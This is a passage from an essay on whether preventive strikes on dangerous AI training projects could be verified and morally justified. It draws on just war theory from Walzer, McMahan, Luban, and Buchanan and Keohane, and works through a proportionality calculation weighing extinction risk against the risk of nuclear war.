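The red lines that outsiders can see most easily are generally the furthest from the danger. Satellites can find a huge data center campus years before anyone trains a model there, but bombing every such campus would mean attacking a large part of the cloud business. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that civilian and military AI are often identical, so inspectors would need deep access to a country's commercial and military secrets to tell them apart.

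A compute cap is hard to check from a distance, although it sounds more precise. An Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 operations a second during real training. A thousand of them would fit in an ordinary warehouse and reach the cap of 10^24 operations in MIRI's draft treaty in about a month. The coalition would need to know where the chips were before the run began, which is a reason to register chips at the factory.

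A refusal to admit inspectors is probably the best red line for a treaty, because everyone, including the builder, can tell when it has been crossed, and the builder can easily avoid punishment by letting inspectors in. But a refusal does not prove that the builder is doing anything dangerous. A company may be protecting trade secrets, and a government may fear, as Iran does, that inspectors will help an enemy choose its targets. A coalition would have trouble convincing anyone that it would go to war over a refusal alone. A threat to cut off the builder's chip supplies would be more believable, because carrying it out would do the coalition much less harm.

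## Can a preventive strike on a dangerous AI project be morally justified?

A preventive strike could be wrong even if a government is able to carry it out and its target believes the threat. Most philosophers who write about preventive war think it is rarely justified, largely because it kills people who have attacked nobody. Some allow an exception when the danger is nearly certain or catastrophic. People who expect AI to cause human extinction believe it poses such a danger.

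### The conditions for a just war

Just war theory is a tradition of moral thought, much of it originally Christian, about when a state may go to war and how its soldiers may fight. It predates the UN Charter by many centuries, and a war can satisfy one while violating the other. In most versions, a state needs a just cause, such as defense against aggression. It must also have no peaceful way to achieve its aim, expect the good to outweigh the harm, and have a reasonable chance of success. The decision must come from a proper authority, which once meant a sovereign ruler and for many people now means the UN Security Council.

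In an essay for the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, Kaufman argues that a preventive war can be morally justified if it is necessary and proportionate, although the UN Charter reserves the decision for the Security Council. Lango's *Preventive Wars and Just War Principles* also focuses on joint action by many states.

A patient coalition could try peaceful alternatives and seek broad support before bombing a data center. It is less clear that the strike would succeed, since it would probably only delay the project.

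Just cause is harder to establish, because a project that has harmed nobody has committed no aggression. However, the philosopher Jeff McMahan points out in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* that all self-defense is aimed at future harm, since nobody can prevent harm that has already happened. An attack under way is very good evidence that more harm is coming. If only evidence mattered, other evidence could in principle be just as good.

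### Walzer's test and the reckless developer

The best-known standard for striking first comes from the American philosopher Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Under it, a state may strike first when an enemy clearly intends to injure it and is actively preparing to do so, and when waiting or doing anything other than fighting would be much riskier. This is looser than Daniel Webster's test in the Caroline dispute, because the attack need not be moments away. Walzer used it to defend Israel's first strike on Egypt in June 1967, but he rejected preventive war against more distant dangers.

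A government building an AI system to disable a rival's nuclear forces could meet all three parts of Walzer's test. A reckless developer could not, because it does not intend to injure anyone and its training run is preparation for a product launch rather than an attack.

A treaty would somewhat strengthen the coalition's case for a strike. Walzer did not count an ordinary arms race as a threat unless it broke limits that the states had accepted, formally or tacitly. A compute cap would be such a limit for the countries that signed the treaty, though breaking the cap would still not show an intent to injure anyone.

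The coalition's strongest argument would be the danger of waiting, since the developer could copy a finished model and hide it. But Walzer also asks whether there are alternatives to fighting, and one here would be to cut off the developer's supply of chips.

A supporter of strikes could object that intent should not matter, because carelessness can kill as surely as malice. David Luban, a professor of law and philosophy at Georgetown University, considers this objection in *Preventive War* (2004). He grants that a victim is equally dead whether killed by terrorism or by poison from a foreign factory. But if the size of the harm were enough to justify an attack, any state that knowingly emitted large amounts of greenhouse gas would become a permissible target. Luban thinks such a doctrine allows far too many wars.

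The supporter could reply that climate change is slow enough to leave time for other remedies, while a superintelligence might leave none. That would justify a narrower rule, covering only unintended harms that are sudden and irreversible. The rule is defensible, but a government could invoke it only by relying on a forecast.

### Would permission to strike multiply wars?

The basic argument for preventive war is that a state's security is worth defending and that it may be better to fight now than later. Luban accepts that both claims are sometimes true, but he expects that wars would become too frequent and too routine if states generally followed a rule that let them act on such claims.

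Luban argues in part that such a rule would permit many more wars, including a first strike by India on Pakistan or by Pakistan on India. It would also permit them when governments' judgment is least reliable, since reasonable people disagree about distant threats and leaders seldom think clearly when the stakes are high. Worst of all, rivals would become legitimate targets for each other, so a state that knew its rival was permitted to attack would have a new reason to attack first. Luban also worries that governments would exaggerate threats, but he puts less weight on this because his other objections apply to honest governments too.

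The objection applies closely to AI, because a general permission to bomb dangerous projects would let the United States and China bomb each other. Their leaders would rely on experts whose estimates of the danger range from below 1 percent to above 99 percent.

Luban's opponents usually cite Hitler, whom Britain and France might have stopped with few losses in the mid-1930s. Luban thinks this example shows that preventive war might be right against a regime like Hitler's, which glorified violence and was openly rearming. The example does not support letting every state wage preventive war.

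### Who may be killed?

The other main objection would apply even if preventive wars were rare. McMahan's *The conditions of liability to preventive attack* distinguishes four ways to justify killing someone intentionally: desert, consent, liability and necessity. Neither desert nor consent is plausible for the targets of a preventive war, so the justification would have to be liability or necessity.

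People are morally liable to be attacked if they have forfeited their right not to be attacked through something they did, and if attacking them is a necessary and proportionate way to stop a threat. Killing them then does not wrong them. Under a justification of necessity, the attacker overrides the rights of people who have not forfeited them, in order to prevent something worse. Those people are wronged, and they or their families are owed compensation.

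Traditional just war theory holds that soldiers are liable to attack because they threaten others. McMahan notes in *The Ethics of Killing in War* that "innocent" in this tradition means "currently harmless". Soldiers in their barracks in peacetime are currently harmless, so the theory has trouble explaining how anyone could be liable to a preventive attack. The difficulty is greater for the engineers, guards and technicians at a data center, who are not soldiers.

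McMahan rejects the traditional test. In his view, people are liable if they are morally responsible for a threat of wrongful harm, and they can become responsible before they attack. His 2006 essay describes three ways this can happen. A person may have committed an offense that itself raises the risk of an attack, like a violent husband who holds his wife captive. He may have begun to plan a killing. Or he may merely have formed the intention to kill, if his victim could somehow know it. A child whose genes made him almost certain to become a murderer would not yet have done anything. Society might have to confine him, but this would treat him unjustly, and society would owe him compensation.

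McMahan's example of the first kind among states is a hypothetical Iraq that had kept illicit weapons after 1991. Possessing them would have broken the ceasefire and made an attack more likely. A training run that breaches an AI treaty is similar, provided the run really is dangerous. A country that never signed the treaty has broken no promise, but a supporter of strikes could argue that exposing everyone on Earth to a serious risk is wrong whether or not the country signed.

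### Engineers, guards and patients

McMahan wrote about soldiers, but one of his examples resembles the case of an AI developer who means no harm. A careful driver in a well-maintained car loses control through a freak event and veers toward a pedestrian, who can save himself only by killing her. McMahan thinks the pedestrian is permitted to kill her because she chose an activity she knew carried a small risk of killing someone. He admits that not everyone agrees.

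Like the driver, an engineer who helps train a forbidden model has chosen a risky activity, and she has less excuse if experts have warned of the danger. On McMahan's account, she could be liable even if she sincerely believed the model would cure diseases, because good faith removes blame but not necessarily liability. But she is liable only if the model would in fact kill people, since McMahan finds it hard to believe that anyone becomes liable to be killed just by appearing dangerous. The attackers therefore could not know whether she was liable without knowing whether the model would kill people, and the experts disagree about that.

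Guards and maintenance staff have a much stronger claim to protection. McMahan thinks soldiers can be liable partly because they join an organization that may order them to kill, and they will probably obey. People who take jobs checking badges or repairing pumps at a data center make no such commitment. Patients whose hospital keeps its records there have no responsibility for what else the data center's computers are doing.

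A raid on a data center would mostly kill the people least responsible for the training run. The executives and officials who ordered the run would bear the most responsibility, but they would probably be somewhere else. Preventive war has the same problem, since the leaders who plan aggression are seldom the people killed when another state strikes first to prevent it.

Supporters have a good reply, which is that the strike is meant to destroy chips. An army that attacks a barracks intends to kill the soldiers, but a night raid on an almost empty building might kill very few people, and none of them intentionally. McMahan sets a lower bar for justifying deaths that are only a side effect, although the people saved must still outnumber those killed. He thought there was a very strong case that Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor was legitimate, partly because he believed it had caused no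 casualties. In fact, it killed a French technician and others.

The strike might kill people in the building, but if it led to a war, many more people would die who had even less to do with the project. The attackers could foresee that risk.

### McMahan's exception

If the people killed are not liable, only necessity could justify the attack. The attackers would almost certainly kill people to prevent a speculative harm, which they must discount for uncertainty. McMahan concludes that only harms "near-apocalyptic in magnitude" would still be large enough after the discount to justify the attack, at least when the attackers kill intentionally and on the scale of a war.

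McMahan was not writing about AI, but human extinction plainly falls within his exception, so advocates of strikes can accept most of his case against preventive war. They would still have to meet his demand for evidence. In the 2006 essay, he doubted that anyone can predict a state's actions reliably enough to justify starting a war, and invited those who disagreed to check the forecasts in last year's newspapers. Someone who wants to bomb an unfinished model has to predict how the finished model will behave, as well as what the people running it will do.

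### Rogue states

Luban would allow preventive war only when a rogue state is arming itself to attack. He identifies a rogue state by its militarism, an ideology that favors violence, a record of acting on that ideology, and a growing ability to threaten others. He argues that an attack by such a state can count as imminent because it is very likely, even if it is not due soon, and he suggests a probability of 80 percent as a possible threshold.

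Luban refuses to reach that threshold by adding up small risks. If a country has a 10 percent chance of attacking in any one year, the chance that it will have attacked passes 80 percent within sixteen years. Yet it probably has no plan to attack. He would look instead at its history, policies and intentions. The same weakness affects the argument for bombing a particular laboratory today because some laboratory will eventually build a lethal system if enough of them keep trying.

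Luban's exception would cover few AI projects. A militaristic dictatorship building AI weapons to attack its neighbors might qualify, but a software company in a peaceful country would not. Luban also excludes threats to a country's prosperity, because otherwise Japan could have justified its attack on Pearl Harbor by its dependence on imported raw materials. A government that feared only the economic cost of losing the AI race therefore could not use his exception to justify a strike.

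One of his safeguards, that only the potential victim may strike, would not work for AI. Under this rule, Israel or Iran might have had grounds to attack an Iraq that was building nuclear weapons, but the United States would not have. If an AI system could kill everyone, every state would be a potential victim, so the rule would exclude no one.

### Could an AI treaty provide the review?

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane would permit preventive force only within institutions that hold governments to account. Under the scheme in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), a state would first present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to let impartial reviewers judge afterwards whether its claims had been accurate and its actions proportionate. Governments that had opposed the action would face the same review, and either side could face sanctions.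 If the Council blocked the action, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies.

In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane later became skeptical of that coalition, partly because China and Russia would see it as hostile. They proposed instead that a democratic government could authorize other states in advance to rescue it from a coup or similar violence. A legitimate government could cancel the arrangement at will, so it would not restrain a government determined to protect its own AI project. But an AI treaty could include the same reviews.

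A treaty's inspectors would be well placed to review the case for a strike beforehand. They could examine the chips and the training plans, question the engineers, and publish as much as they safely could. MIRI's draft treaty provides only for a review after a strike. Requiring an independent finding first would be a large improvement, although it might take too long in an emergency.

The later review would be harder, because a fully successful strike would leave no model to test. The treaty could require developers to regularly give the inspectors records of their training runs, which might be enough for a rough judgment.

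Accountability would also be lopsided. The reviewers could punish a coalition for bombing a harmless project, but if a government wrongly blocked a strike and everyone died, nobody would be left to punish it. This could make governments too reluctant to support a justified strike. Erring toward reluctance is probably better, though, because states easily persuade themselves that they are in danger.

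Even an excellent procedure would not answer the objection about who may be killed. In *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures*, McMahan welcomed most of the new laws and institutions that the political scientist Doyle had proposed for judging preventive action, but thought Doyle had largely overlooked an important moral constraint. Establishing through inspections that a model is dangerous does not make a guard responsible for it. A treaty could at least oblige the attackers to compensate the families of people like him who are killed.

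### A proportionality sum

Suppose an AI project has a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction and a strike would remove 30 percent of that risk, or 3 percentage points. If the chance of extinction were 1 percent, the same strike would remove 0.3 points. Suppose also that the strike has a 2 percent chance of starting a nuclear war. If extinction and nuclear war were equally bad, the strike would be worthwhile if the extinction risk were 10 percent, but a terrible mistake if it were 1 percent.

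Extinction is presumably worse than a nuclear war, which some people would probably survive. The table shows how many times worse extinction must be for the strike to break even. It also includes a less effective strike.

| Chance of extinction | Share of the risk removed | Risk averted | How many times worse than nuclear war extinction must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 30 percent | 3 points | 0.7 |
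| 10 percent | 5 percent | 0.5 points | 4 |
| 1 percent | 30 percent | 0.3 points | 6.7 |
| 1 percent | 5 percent | 0.05 points | 40 |

Measured by deaths alone, extinction is four times worse than a nuclear war that kills two billion of the world's eight billion people. At that ratio, the more effective strike would still fail at a 1 percent chance of extinction. But the philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the death of everyone would be far worse than the death of 99 percent, because it would also prevent all future lives. Somebody who agrees might call extinction a thousand times worse than the war, and every strike in the table would then pass easily.

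If extinction is treated as a thousand times worse than nuclear war, much more reckless strikes would also be justified. Reducing the risk of extinction by 0.3 percentage points would outweigh even a 50 percent chance of nuclear war. The justification then depends almost entirely on whether the strike reduces extinction risk at all. If it led the developer to hide its work and hurry, as Iraq did after Osirak, and so raised that risk by 0.1 percentage points, the strike would be unjustified under the same weighting.

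### Why the sum may not settle it

Many theorists would object that the sum counts deaths the attackers cause the same as deaths they fail to prevent. McMahan, in *Pacifism and Moral Theory*, describes a constraint under which killing an innocent person is permissible only to prevent something "vastly worse". A margin of 3 to 2 would fall far short. But the constraint is not absolute, so a strike against a large enough danger could satisfy it.

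A supporter might add that bystanders would also gain from the strike. If someone in Brazil accepted the 10 percent figure, she might well agree to a strike that cut her risk of dying from AI to 7 percent and added at most 2 percentage points of risk from nuclear war. But if she thought the original risk was 1 percent, the strike could make her less safe without her consent.

Walzer doubted that anyone could do such calculations. As Luban explains, Walzer thought they would require knowledge that could come only from experiments in which some wars were fought and others avoided. For AI, there is not even a history of similar systems from which to estimate the danger. The 10 percent and the 1 percent are opinions, and using them in a calculation makes them look more exact than they are.

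Luban himself objects that a rule has to work for every government that uses it. If twenty governments each did the calculation and any of them could act on the result, the most alarmed would decide for all of them, even if the other nineteen thought it was mistaken. A supporter can answer that refusing to act on forecasts is also a gamble, and that if one of the forecasts of extinction were correct, nobody would survive to change the rule. That is a serious answer, but it supports agreeing on a shared estimate of the danger more than it supports letting each government act on its own.
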